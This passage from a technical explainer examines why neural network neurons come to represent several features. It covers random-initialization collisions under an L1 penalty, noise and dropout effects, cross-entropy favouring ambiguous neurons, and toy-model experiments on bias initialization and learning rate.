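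## How random initialization can put two features on one neuron

Lecomte and colleagues built a small network in which some features never separate, although it has at least one neuron for each of them. If these features shared a dimension only because training stopped early, they should separate with more training. The network closely resembles the compressing network of Elhage and colleagues, so we can follow the weights step by step and see what keeps the features together.

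### The model and its equally good solutions

The network rebuilds a list x of n features in the same way, but without biases:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx).

Column i of W is still the feature direction wᵢ, and its component wᵢₖ is the weight between feature i and neuron k. (Lecomte and colleagues use the transpose of this matrix, so they write ReLU(WWᵀx).) But the network now has at least as many neurons as features (m ≥ n). Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1, and the loss includes an L1 penalty of strength λ on the neurons' activations.

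When only feature i is present, the activations are the components of wᵢ, and the output for feature j is ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ). Adding up the loss over the n possible inputs gives

L = Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁ ],

where ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the components of wᵢ. To rebuild every input exactly, each direction must have length 1, and no two directions may be less than 90 degrees apart. For a given length, the L1 penalty is smallest when a direction lies along the axis of a single neuron.

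The network can meet all these conditions by giving each feature its own neuron, or by putting two features on one neuron with weights 1 and −1, because their inner product is then −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. A neuron can hold at most two features, because with three, two would have the same sign and interfere with each other. With 256 features, the number of neurons in use can therefore be anything from 128 to 256.

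All these arrangements have the same loss. The penalty keeps each weight slightly below 1, by the same amount whether or not the neuron is shared, and the total loss is about nλ when λ is small. Which arrangement the network ends up with therefore depends on its initial weights and what happens during training.

### From many small weights to one large one

The weights start as independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of roughly 1/√m. Each feature direction is therefore spread over all the neurons at first. Gradient descent then changes it at the rate

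dwᵢ/dt = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)wⱼ − λ sign(wᵢ),

where t is training time and we have absorbed constant factors into t and λ. *Incidental polysemanticity* treats the three terms as forces:

- Feature benefit, (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)wᵢ, lengthens the direction until its length is 1.
- Interference, the sum over the other features, pushes wᵢ away from every direction less than 90 degrees from it.
- Regularization, λ sign(wᵢ), moves all nonzero weights towards zero at the same speed.

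To see how a feature ends up on a single neuron, we can leave out interference for the moment. The absolute value of each nonzero weight then changes at the rate

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)|wᵢₖ| − λ.

Growth is proportional to the size of the weight, while the pull towards zero is the same for all weights. A weight therefore grows if its absolute value is above the threshold

θ = λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)

and shrinks if it is below. Suppose that a feature has weights of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.3 on three neurons, and λ is 0.12, which is unrealistically large but keeps the numbers simple. The squared length is 0.7, so the threshold is 0.12/0.3 = 0.4. The weights of 0.6 and 0.5 grow, at rates of 0.06 and 0.03, while the weight of −0.3 shrinks towards zero.

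The threshold is also why λ has to be small. The starting weights are only about 1/√m in size, so a λ much larger than that would put the threshold above all of them, and the penalty would wipe out the whole direction at once.

As a direction gets longer, the threshold rises. The length soon changes only slowly, because feature benefit and regularization nearly balance. Setting the rate of change of ‖wᵢ‖² to zero gives

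(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)‖wᵢ‖² ≈ λ‖wᵢ‖₁,

and the threshold becomes

θ ≈ ‖wᵢ‖²/‖wᵢ‖₁.

The right-hand side is an average of the weights' absolute values that counts larger weights more. Unless all the remaining weights are equal in size, the smallest is below this average and the largest is above it. Neurons therefore drop out one after another until only one is left. The size of its weight then equals the threshold, and the weight stays close to 1 or −1.

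Under the same equation, the gap between the absolute values of two nonzero weights grows in proportion to its size, at the rate 1 − ‖wᵢ‖², so a smaller weight can never overtake a larger one. Without interference, each feature therefore ends up on the neuron where its random initial weight was largest in absolute value.

This takes a time of order 1/λ. When m′ neurons still have nonzero weights, a typical weight is about 1/√m′, so ‖wᵢ‖₁ is about √m′ and the gaps grow at a rate of about λ√m′. Halving the number of remaining neurons therefore takes a time of order 1/(λ√m′). Each halving takes longer than the one before, so the last few eliminations take up most of the time. Between the first eliminations and the last, m′ falls roughly as 1/(λt)².

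Victor Lecomte's code, *Numerical simulation of the sparsification of an encoding*, simulates this process for one feature with 100,000 neurons and a λ of 0.00001, again without interference. For these settings, the formula predicts that about 100 neurons remain at t = 10,000 and only one at t = 100,000. This is the firmest part of the theory, because Lecomte and colleagues can prove how fast ‖wᵢ‖₁ falls, given some assumptions about the starting weights and a length that changes slowly.

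### Benign and malign collisions

Interference matters little at the start if there are many more neurons than features. The random starting directions have inner products of about 1/√m, so interference from all the other features adds up to a force of order n/m along wᵢ, while feature benefit is of order 1. Lecomte and colleagues conclude that feature benefit dominates whenever m ≥ n. But by this estimate the two forces are similar in size at m = n, so the argument is more convincing for wider networks.

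Interference becomes important later, when two features have few nonzero weights left and overlap on a single neuron k. Their inner product is then wᵢₖwⱼₖ, and its sign determines what happens to the two features.

If the weights have opposite signs, their product is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, so the features don't interfere and both weights can keep growing. Lecomte and colleagues call this a benign collision. For example, the feature with weights of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.3 might be joined by a second feature that starts with −0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Both have their largest weight on the first neuron, with opposite signs. Their inner product starts at −0.28 and becomes more negative as the first neuron's weights grow. The features end up with weights close to 1 and −1 on that neuron, and the other two neurons are unused.

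If the weights have the same sign, the collision is malign, and interference reduces wᵢₖ at the rate wᵢₖwⱼₖ² and wⱼₖ at the rate wⱼₖwᵢₖ². With weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the larger falls at a rate of 0.045 and the smaller at 0.075, so the gap between them widens. One weight, or sometimes both, soon drops to zero, and a different neuron has to represent the corresponding feature.

Lecomte and colleagues argue for this informally and have no theorem about all three forces acting together. They can't say how likely a feature's largest starting weight is to remain its largest, since a malign collision can eliminate it. They suggest studying the limit of very small λ, where interference would act much faster than regularization. One could then perhaps assume that no two directions are less than 90 degrees apart while the weights become sparse.

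### How many neurons end up shared

Even so, a simple estimate of the number of shared neurons is possible. A feature's largest starting weight is equally likely to be on any neuron, so two given features have theirs on the same neuron with probability 1/m. The weights have opposite signs in half of these cases. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of benign collisions is

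n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m.

The n² is there for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. A room of 23 people contains 253 pairs, so a match is likely even though there are 365 days to choose from. Likewise, a network can have many more neurons than features and still have some collisions. For 256 features, the formula gives:

| Neurons | Expected shared neurons | Features that share | Idle neurons |
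|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 50% | 64 |
| 512 | 32 | 25% | 288 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12.5% | 784 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 3% | 3,844 |
| 16,384 | 1 | 0.8% | 16,129 |

The expected number of collisions falls below one only when the network has more than about 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature. At that width, about 63% of networks would still have at least one shared neuron if collisions are roughly independent.

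The formula counts pairs of features, so it should be less accurate when there are few neurons, because three or more features may have their largest weight on the same one. With 256 neurons, only about 40 start out with the largest weights of two or more features, at least one positive and one negative. But features displaced by malign collisions can form new pairs elsewhere. Each neuron can be treated as having two places, one for a positive weight and one for a negative weight. If 256 features end up at random in 256 of the 512 places, both places on a given neuron are filled with a probability of about 1/4, which again gives 64 shared neurons.

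Lecomte and colleagues trained the model with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of shared neurons fell in proportion to 1/m, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. This is good evidence that the estimate describes this model, despite the gaps in the theory. But the number of features was always 256, so the experiment didn't test the dependence on n², and the figure for 16,384 neurons is an extrapolation.

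By this formula, the expected number of shared neurons falls below one only when there are more than n²/4 neurons, which is 25 million for 10,000 features. Lecomte and colleagues therefore consider widening a network much less realistic as a way to prevent accidental sharing than as a way to fix a shortage of dimensions, which ends once there are as many dimensions as features. But the proportion of features that share a neuron is n/2m, which is one half when m = n and 5% when there are ten neurons per feature. So in this model, accidents can account for a large part of the sharing only if there aren't many more neurons than features.

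### The same geometry from a different cause

A benign collision produces an antipodal pair, but the capacity account also predicts such pairs for sparse features when dimensions are scarce. The tests Elhage and colleagues use on their toy models can't distinguish the two cases. The researchers examine WᵀW, whose off-diagonal entries are the inner products between feature directions. They also project all the other features onto a feature's direction and add up the squares. The sum is 0 for a feature with a dimension to itself and 1 for each member of an antipodal pair, whether the pair resulted from a collision or from limited capacity.

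Each feature in such a pair has a capacity of one half. Elhage and colleagues treat any capacity between 0 and 1 as superposition, so half of the features in the 256-neuron network would count as being in superposition. This conflicts with their own definition, under which none of the features qualify because superposition requires more features than dimensions.

In the capacity model of Scherlis and colleagues, the best solution uses every available dimension as long as extra capacity still lowers the loss. In the network with 256 neurons, however, the 128 features that share neurons have a combined capacity of 64, and the other 128 have a combined capacity of 128. That total of 192 leaves 64 of the 256 dimensions unused, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain why two features share a neuron.

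This difference is easy to see in a toy model because we know all the features. In a trained language model or image classifier, a neuron that appears idle may represent a feature that nobody has identified, and researchers can't add up the capacities of features they don't know about.

Shi and colleagues propose a measure that better identifies the cause. They define the benefit of superposition as how much it reduces reconstruction error compared with the best arrangement of perpendicular directions in the same number of dimensions. The benefit is positive for two sparse features in a single dimension, because the alternative is to drop one of them. It is exactly zero in the model of Lecomte and colleagues, because separate neurons would reconstruct the inputs just as well.

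The same two feature directions can therefore fit both accounts, which differ on why the features share a neuron. Deciding between the accounts requires knowing how else the network could have arranged the features, or how its weights developed during training.

### What happens when features occur together

The calculations so far rely on the strong assumption that no input contains two features. A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* suspected that the result was very sensitive to this assumption. The reader predicted that sharing would fall sharply, probably to zero with enough training, if each feature occurred independently and often enough. Lecomte replied that the assumption was fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. He expected the competition between neurons to dominate most of the time but agreed that it would be good to test this. The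 post has no experiment that varies how often features occur together.

Suppose that two features share a neuron with weights of 1 and −1, that another neuron is idle, and that the two features occur together with probability q. When they do, their contributions cancel, as they did in one dimension, and the squared error of 2 adds 2q to the expected loss. The activation is then zero, which lowers the penalty by 2λ, so the net increase in expected loss is 2q(1 − λ). With separate neurons, the network would not make this error.

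If each feature occurs independently with probability p, then q = p² and the added loss is again 2p², which is very small for rare features. Under Shi and colleagues' formula, each feature loses about 11% of its variance at p = 0.1 and about 1% at p = 0.01.

A higher loss doesn't guarantee that training will separate the pair, however. To do so, it would have to raise one feature's weight on the idle neuron from zero to some small value s. The network uses the same weight to write to the neuron and to read from it, so the effect on the output is proportional to s². To a first approximation, the change reduces the expected error by 2p²s² and increases the expected penalty by λps. When s is close to zero, s² is much smaller than s, so the increase in the penalty is larger and regularization pushes the weight back to zero. Further growth lowers the loss only once s exceeds

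λ/(4p).

With λ = 0.001, for instance, the weight would have to reach 0.0025 if p is 0.1, or 0.025 if p is 0.01.

By this estimate, two features that already share a neuron are at a local optimum, so longer training alone would not separate them. The reader's prediction could still be right if co-occurrence affects the weights earlier, while the features have sizeable weights on other neurons. This is more likely when p is large compared with λ, so an experiment would have to vary both the penalty strength and the feature frequency.

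### What the L1 penalty does

The same reader argued that benign collisions wouldn't increase the loss without the penalty either, so removing it might produce even more polysemantic neurons. Lecomte agreed that every neuron would then have a nonzero weight for every feature, but doubted that this should be called polysemanticity, because only the penalty gives this layer a privileged basis.

The penalty also holds a shared pair together. If one of the two directions turns gradually towards the axis of an idle neuron, the angle between them falls from 180 to 90 degrees, so the network rebuilds every input perfectly throughout. Without the penalty, the loss is flat along this path, and small random changes could carry the weights from one end to the other. With the penalty, the sum of that direction's absolute weights rises from 1 to 1.41 at the halfway point before returning to 1, so the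 shared and unshared arrangements have equal loss but are separated by a barrier of higher loss.

An L1 penalty can help cause polysemantic neurons, even though researchers also use it to reduce them. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, all neurons respond to all features at the start. The penalty removes most of this mixing by concentrating each feature on one neuron, but benign collisions remain. This is compatible with the results of *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), whose toy networks reached more polysemantic solutions when the penalty was too weak and performed worse when it was too strong.

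In the 2022 work, networks that started with negative average biases and were trained without a penalty became about as monosemantic as the best ones trained with a penalty, and reached a lower loss. This supports the idea that initial values can affect how many neurons are shared, although the networks and the task were different.

### A hidden layer without a ReLU

Katta, another reader, pointed out that the hidden layer has no nonlinearity and asked whether the features were aligned with the neurons. Katta thought a nonlinear hidden layer with more neurons than features would make a more convincing demonstration. Lecomte answered that the penalty was strong enough to align the features with the neurons. In the experiments that counted shared neurons, all weights ended up at 0 or close to 1 or −1. He also thought that every solution with the lowest loss was aligned this way. This follows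 because spreading a feature over several neurons raises the penalty without improving the reconstruction.

A benign collision is possible in this model because the hidden layer has no ReLU, so a neuron can represent one feature with a positive activation and the other with a negative one. A ReLU would set the negative activation to zero, and the network would lose the second feature. To represent both features, the neuron would need positive weights for both, which makes the collision malign in this model. The neurons of InceptionV1 have a ReLU, and the one that responds to cats and cars has a positive activation for both. The model therefore shows that accidental sharing is possible, but it doesn't reproduce the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron.

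*Incidental polysemanticity* mentions another way such a neuron could be harmless. If two features never occur in the same context, the rest of the network can use the context to tell which one is present, so the features could share a neuron even if both had positive activations. Lecomte and colleagues describe a possible toy model of this case in a working note, but their theory and experiments concern features with opposite signs.

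Lecomte and colleagues also acknowledge that their model uses the same weights for writing and reading. They expect this simplification to make little difference, because two separate sets of weights would become similar during training. The L1 penalty is a more serious limitation, since networks seldom have one on their activations, and it is not the main reason some of their layers have a privileged basis. For the same kind of accident to happen in an ordinary network, something else would have to concentrate each feature on a single neuron. Lecomte and colleagues suggest studying whether nonlinear activation functions or layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations, could do this.

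## Noise, redundancy and other causes that need no shortage

An L1 penalty can lead to accidental sharing, and *What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports, from both theory and experiments, that noise in the neurons' activity can too.

The effect of noise on alignment between features and neurons depends on the noise's distribution. In the network from the previous section, only the penalty distinguishes the neurons' axes from other directions. If we replace the penalty with independent Gaussian noise of equal strength on every neuron, nothing favors aligning features with neurons, because this noise has the same distribution after any rotation. Noise that moves each activation up or down by a fixed amount lacks this symmetry, so it could in principle distinguish the neurons' axes.

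Noise in this hidden layer also favors shared neurons over separate ones, which would otherwise perform equally well. When only feature j is present, the output for feature i should be 0. If each feature has its own neuron, the ReLU at the output for feature i receives only noise. It removes the negative half and leaves an average squared error of σ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each neuron. If the two features share a neuron with weights 1 and −1, the ReLU receives −1 plus the noise, so weak noise causes no error.

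Sharing then gives the lowest loss, though at σ = 0.1 it reduces the loss on that output by only 0.005. An accidental pairing can therefore be slightly useful, but low loss doesn't require it. Slightly negative biases, which this network lacks, would remove much of the noise without any sharing.

### How noise makes neurons specialise

The effects of noise are easier to follow in a hidden layer with a ReLU. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (2023), Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues added Gaussian noise to images, not to the neurons, and trained a network to rebuild the clean originals. The network had one hidden layer, with 10,000 neurons in the main experiments, and no penalty on activations.

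The noise nevertheless acted much like a penalty. Let r be the error that the network would make on one output without noise, and let e be the change that the noise makes to that output. The average squared error is then

r² − 2r × (average of e) + (average of e²).

The change e is a sum over neurons. Each neuron contributes its outgoing weight multiplied by the amount that the noise changes its activation. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the neurons less sensitive to noise, and Bricken and colleagues derive three ways it can do this.

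- **Wider margins.** Let z be the weighted sum that a neuron feeds into its ReLU. The noise changes z by a random amount with standard deviation s. If z is far above zero, upward and downward changes cancel on average, and if it is far below zero, the ReLU removes both. Near zero, the ReLU removes more of the downward changes than the upward ones, so the noise raises the average activation. The rise is 0.40s when z is exactly zero and less than 0.01s when z is 2s away from it. Neurons therefore do better when they are clearly on or clearly off.
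- **Sparser activity.** A neuron that is clearly on passes all its noise to the output, while a neuron that is clearly off passes none. This favours keeping a neuron off unless the network needs it to rebuild the image.
- **Specialised weights.** Two active neurons receive the same noisy image, so their errors are correlated if their incoming weights are similar. When both are clearly on, the average product of their errors is proportional to the inner product of those weights. Perpendicular weights reduce it to zero, which favours neurons that detect different things.

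Larger incoming weights don't help a neuron to escape the noise, because they scale up signal and noise alike.

According to an older analysis, training with weak noise can be treated as penalizing how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. Bricken and colleagues found that training with this penalty directly did not produce sparse activity, so the behaviour around the ReLU's threshold seems essential. Their tests of other activation functions support this. GELU and ELU, which are also nearly flat on one side, generally gave sparse activity under noise, while the symmetric sigmoid and tanh functions did not.

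In the main experiments, fewer neurons responded to each image as the noise increased. The biases became negative and settled near a common value, so about the same number of neurons fired for every image. With enough noise, many neurons in networks trained on raw pixels came to detect edges or small spots that contrast with their surroundings, as neurons in the early visual system of animals do. The activity stayed sparse after the researchers gradually removed the noise.

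The effect also appeared in a small language model with three blocks when Bricken and colleagues added noise before each multilayer perceptron during the first part of training. At one of the stronger noise settings, the share of active neurons fell from 17% to 6% in the first block, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third, with no significant loss of performance. But the accuracy of the image classifier AlexNet on new images dropped by about 20 percentage points and didn't recover when the noise stopped.

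Bricken and colleagues suggest that training with noise might help remove polysemantic neurons. This could work because a neuron shared between features responds more weakly to each. If a neuron's incoming weights have a fixed length and point at one of two features with perpendicular directions, it responds to that feature with strength 1. If the weights point halfway between the two, it responds to each with a strength of only 0.71, while the noise is as strong as before. Sharing therefore brings the neuron closer to its threshold when either feature is present.

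But a neuron that fires for only 2% of inputs can still fire for two unrelated features, so sparse activity does not establish monosemanticity. Bricken and colleagues did not count how many features each neuron represented. Their results are compatible with accidental sharing, since noise could remove most of the initial mixing, as the L1 penalty does, and still leave some chance pairings. In that case, the pressure towards specialised neurons lowers the loss, but no advantage over separate neurons explains the remaining pairings.

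Noise inside a network may also have little effect. When Bricken and colleagues added it only before the second or third layer of a three-layer network, training made the weights and biases of the earlier layers very large. The signal became much larger than the noise, which weakened the pressure towards sparse activity. Internal noise can therefore concentrate features on single neurons only if something prevents this growth, such as a limit on the size of the weights, or offsets it, such as noise that grows with the signal.

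### Spreading features out for protection

Noise can also favour spreading a feature over many neurons. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, examine dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random fraction D of the neurons. If a layer has no redundancy, dropout destroys a fraction D of the information it carries. The next layer loses the same fraction of what remains, so after N layers the amount left is about

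C(1 − D)ᴺ,

where C is the amount of information a layer could carry without noise. If the layers store information redundantly and can repair the damage each time, the network can carry about C(1 − D) all the way through. With 20% dropout and ten layers, this is 80% of C, compared with 11% without redundancy.

Redundancy places one feature on several neurons, whereas polysemanticity places several features on one neuron. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list redundancy as a possible cause of polysemantic neurons, but the one doesn't automatically lead to the other. If each of n features occupies r of the m neurons, the average neuron serves

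nr/m

features. With 100 features on three neurons each, a layer of 100 neurons has an average of three features per neuron. A layer of 300 neurons could give every feature three neurons of its own. Redundancy forces neurons to share only when m is less than nr.

Even then, simple copies may not be the best use of the neurons. Suppose a network has to protect two features, with strengths f₁ and f₂, against the loss of any one neuron. With copies, it needs four neurons: two for f₁ and two for f₂. But three are enough if they hold

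f₁, f₂ and f₁ + f₂,

provided the network can tell which neuron is missing, because any two of these numbers determine the third. The third neuron is polysemantic, and it makes the protection cheaper.

This kind of sharing fits neither main account neatly. The capacity account would predict separate neurons, because there are more neurons than features. The byproduct account treats sharing as incidental, but here it has a purpose. Neurons are still scarce in one sense, because the layer has too few to protect every feature by copying it.

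The coding argument also explains why a layer with one neuron per feature might have room for protection. Marshall and Kirchner calculate how many dimensions an ideal code would need for sparse features. For features present 10% of the time, with strengths recorded to 32 bits, their formula gives about 0.11 dimensions per feature, which would in principle leave most of the layer free to hold redundant information. But an ideal code may be very hard to read. Marshall and Kirchner construct a task for which, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast method can decode the optimal code, so a real network will probably need considerably more room.

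They also trained an image autoencoder with different amounts of dropout and measured how the variance of its activations was spread across directions in activation space. With more dropout, the variance was concentrated in fewer directions, as it would be if neurons repeated each other's information. In a separate test, a very deep network trained with dropout preserved some information about its input through the layers, while a network without such training lost it exponentially.

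Both results are evidence of redundancy, but we can infer little from them about how many features a neuron responds to. Four neurons with activations f₁, f₁, f₂ and f₂ have all their variance in two directions, and so do three neurons with activations f₁, f₂ and f₁ + f₂, but only the second group contains a polysemantic neuron. Marshall and Kirchner did not identify the error-correcting code that their network had learned, so we can't tell from their experiments whether the redundant neurons are copies of other neurons or mixtures of features.

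When training with dropout produces mixtures because they protect more information than copies would, the sharing is adaptive in the historical sense. It is also optimal for the training loss, and it is necessary if no arrangement of separate neurons gives enough protection. But dropout is normally turned off after training, so a mixture that was useful during training may no longer serve any purpose in the finished network.

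### When an ambiguous neuron lowers the loss

A redundant code is useful because the network can recover the features from it. But a neuron can also lower the loss while making two features impossible to distinguish. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic ran into this problem in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) when trying to build language models without superposition. In the most extreme versions, only one neuron could be active at a time, which ruled out superposition because features could no longer share neurons in overlapping combinations. Individual neurons still responded to several features.

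Their explanation uses a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Every input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is always followed by its own token (a word or part of a word). Language models train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token.

Suppose the neuron fires only for A. The model then predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron is on, and gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3 when it is off. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The ambiguous neuron is better because it narrows the four possible tokens to two on every input, whereas the neuron for A leaves three possible tokens on three quarters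 of inputs.

We can extend the example to n equally common features, k of which activate the neuron. With q = k/n, the loss is

ln n + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

Without the neuron, the loss on n features would be ln n. The neuron reduces the loss by the entropy of its output, which is greatest when the neuron is on half the time. With 100 features, the best neuron therefore responds to 50 of them, and those 50 need not be related.

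The result depends on the loss function. *Towards Monosemanticity* notes that squared error may give the same loss for polysemantic and monosemantic neurons, or a lower loss for monosemantic ones when features differ in importance. The four-feature example shows both possibilities if we apply squared error to the predicted probabilities. In the last two rows, A occurs in 34% of inputs and each of the other features in 22%.

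| Frequency of A | Neuron fires for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 25% | A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 34% | A | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 34% | A and B | 0.68 | 0.49 |

When all features are equally common, squared error favours neither a shared neuron nor a neuron for A alone. When A is somewhat more common, squared error favours the neuron for A alone, but cross-entropy still favours the shared one. A toy model trained on squared error may therefore underestimate how strongly training favours shared neurons in language models.

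No readout can distinguish A from B, as in McGrath's "confused feature" regime. But the features in McGrath's case often occur together, while A and B never do.

The example does involve a shortage of neurons, though not superposition. With three neurons, the model could assign one each to A, B and C and recognise D when none of them fires. It would then predict every token correctly, with no polysemantic neurons. Two neurons would also be enough if both could fire at once, with one firing for A and B and the other for A and C. Mixed neurons save space here, but they stop lowering the loss once the network has three neurons.

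Applied to language models, the argument therefore assumes that there are more useful distinctions to draw than there are neurons. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues think this is generally true, and conclude that architectural changes alone can't make language models fully monosemantic. Under that assumption, sharing neurons between features minimizes the loss, so training can produce it. In the one-neuron model, the loss can't fall below 0.82 without sharing.

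### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists study a similar phenomenon in the brain. According to Black and colleagues, they usually call it mixed selectivity and have had the tools to identify and study it only for the last decade or two. Lecomte and colleagues use the term in the subtitle of their workshop paper.

Mixed responses can be useful in their own right when a later stage has to combine two properties. Let a and b each be 1 if a property is present and 0 if it is absent, and suppose the network has to report whether exactly one of them is present. If one neuron represents a and another represents b, no weighted sum of the two gives the right answer, because a sum that rises with each property rises even further with both. Two neurons that both respond to a + b can solve the problem:

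| a | b | First neuron: ReLU(a + b) | Second neuron: ReLU(a + b − 1) | First minus twice the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If a stands for "contains a cat" and b for "contains a car", the first neuron looks polysemantic. The benefit depends on the ReLU, because a later weighted sum of purely linear mixtures, such as the rotated pair of features, is itself a weighted sum of a and b.

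Mixing also loses information. The two neurons have the same activations, 1 and 0, for a cat alone and for a car alone, so later layers cannot use them to distinguish the two. This matters if the network has another task that requires the distinction. To name the object as well, for example, it would need different or additional neurons.

The task doesn't require polysemantic neurons, however. The network could instead use

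ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a).

The first neuron fires only for a cat without a car, and the second only for a car without a cat. Adding them gives the correct answer in all four cases. The task requires at least one neuron whose response depends on both properties, but that neuron need not fire for each of them separately. Both solutions use two neurons and make no errors, so the task loss doesn't favour either, and the starting weights could determine which one the network learns. Sharing is therefore useful in one solution, but the network can do this task equally well without it.

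Mixed responses can also exist before training. If a neuron's incoming weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, its ReLU responds to about half of all features when they appear one at a time. If training then adjusts only the weights applied to these neurons' outputs, their responses stay mixed however many neurons there are. This mixing did not arise because it reduced the loss, but it can still be useful. A weighted sum of enough random ReLU neurons can compute whether exactly one of two properties is present, which a weighted sum of the properties themselves cannot.

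## What happens to the loss when sharing is increased or reduced

Experiments that change how much features share neurons can help decide between the two accounts. If features share neurons because there are too few neurons, separating the features without adding neurons should raise the loss. If the sharing is a byproduct of training, separating them should not raise the loss and may even lower it.

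The accounts also differ on what wider layers and new starting weights should do:

| Change | Capacity account | Incidental account |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the layer | Sharing ends once every feature can have its own dimension | Sharing falls gradually, in proportion to 1/m in the toy model, and continues well past m = n |
| Start from other random weights | Similar loss and a similar amount of sharing | Other features share, and the amount of sharing can change without affecting the loss |
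| Separate features without adding neurons | Loss rises | Loss stays the same or falls |
| Mix features more | Loss rises if training had found the best arrangement | Loss can stay the same over some range |

These predictions assume that training gets close to the lowest possible loss and that only the amount of sharing changes. The second assumption is hard to satisfy, since penalties, sparse weights and unusual starting values all affect more than sharing. For example, if a researcher replaces an L1 penalty with another penalty and the ReLU with a smoother function in the same run, they can't tell which replacement changed the sharing.

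### Equal loss with very different neurons

The most direct test comes from Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger, in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. Their main task has n = 512 features. Each is present with probability 1/64 and then has a random strength between 0 and 1, so an average input contains eight. A fixed random matrix P compresses the list of strengths f into 64 numbers, and the network has to recover the original list:

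- input: x = Pf
- hidden layer: h = ReLU(Ax + b)
- output: y = Bh

The loss is the squared error between y and f. Training adjusts A, B and b but not P. The researchers can therefore vary the number of hidden neurons, m, while keeping the input at 64 dimensions.

To score a neuron, they present each feature alone at strength 1 and divide the neuron's largest response by the sum of all its positive responses. A neuron that responds with 0.8 to one feature and 0.2 to another scores 0.8. They generally call a neuron monosemantic if it scores above 0.999, which means the other 511 features together contribute less than a thousandth of the total. The cut-off is arbitrary, but many neurons score almost exactly 1.

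Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 neurons at several learning rates, which set the size of the training steps. They describe the final losses as the same, although they mention a slightly lower loss at higher rates in one caption. But the neurons were very different. At low rates, many were polysemantic. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

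The heavy sharing at low learning rates was therefore unnecessary, since a network of the same size reached the same loss with much less sharing. This fits the incidental account in the broad sense that the course of training determined how much the features shared neurons. But the polysemantic neurons do not look like the chance pairs that Lecomte and colleagues described. Most of these neurons responded to most of the features, and Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what the most polysemantic networks were computing.

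They are weakly inclined to think the different solutions are separate minima of the loss. If a path of equal loss connected the solutions, they would expect the number of monosemantic neurons to keep drifting after the loss levelled off. The number did keep rising in networks whose features varied in frequency, but they attribute this to rare features, which take a long time to learn and hardly affect the loss.

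### Starting with silent neurons

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had small positive biases. A negative bias helps because the input is compressed. Two random unit vectors in 64 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.125 in absolute value, and the largest of 511 such products is usually a little under 0.4. A neuron whose incoming weights point along one feature therefore also responds to many others, unless its bias is about −0.4 or lower. In one of the trained networks, the monosemantic neurons began to respond only when their feature reached a strength of about 0.4. When features occurred a quarter as often, which reduced interference, they began to respond at about 0.3.

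This suggested a way to get more monosemantic neurons. Jermyn and colleagues subtracted 1 from every bias before training, which silenced every neuron. Silent neurons produce no gradient, so they also added a small decay that pulled the biases back towards zero. Once some neurons began to fire, training could proceed as usual. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the network would end at a minimum of the original loss.

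With these starting biases, the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested. The starting value mattered little as long as it was below about −1/8, roughly the size of a neuron's input when training begins. With biases closer to zero, the number of monosemantic neurons dropped quickly. The final objective was the same in all these runs, so the starting biases and the path of training must account for the difference.

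### The neurons that stayed polysemantic

Even the most monosemantic of these networks kept some polysemantic neurons, exactly 65 at every learning rate. With 32 input dimensions there were 33, and with 128 there were 130. The number of polysemantic neurons therefore followed the number of input dimensions, not the number of features or the total number of neurons.

Together, these neurons add between 0.09 and 0.16 of each feature's strength to the output for that feature. This improves the network's estimates for weak signals. A monosemantic neuron does not respond to a weak signal, since it probably comes from interference. But sometimes the feature is present at low strength, so the best estimate is slightly above zero.

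The band works almost like a linear map, because its positive biases keep most of the weighted sums in the range that the ReLU leaves unchanged. A linear map of a 64-dimensional input has rank at most 64, so about 64 neurons are enough. Such a map, spread evenly over 512 features, returns 64/512 = 0.125 of each feature's strength, in the middle of the measured range. Jermyn and colleagues don't know why the band is always slightly larger than the input dimension.

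These neurons are polysemantic because the input has too few dimensions, even though the layer has two neurons for every feature. The input holds 512 features in 64 dimensions, so a neuron that responds to weak signs of one feature also responds to the features that overlap with it. Comparing m with n is therefore not enough to tell whether sharing is accidental.

How often features occur matters for the same reason. In networks with 1,024 neurons and half as many features, the share of monosemantic neurons began to fall when the average input contained about 16 features, and almost none remained at about 128.

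### Where separation stops paying

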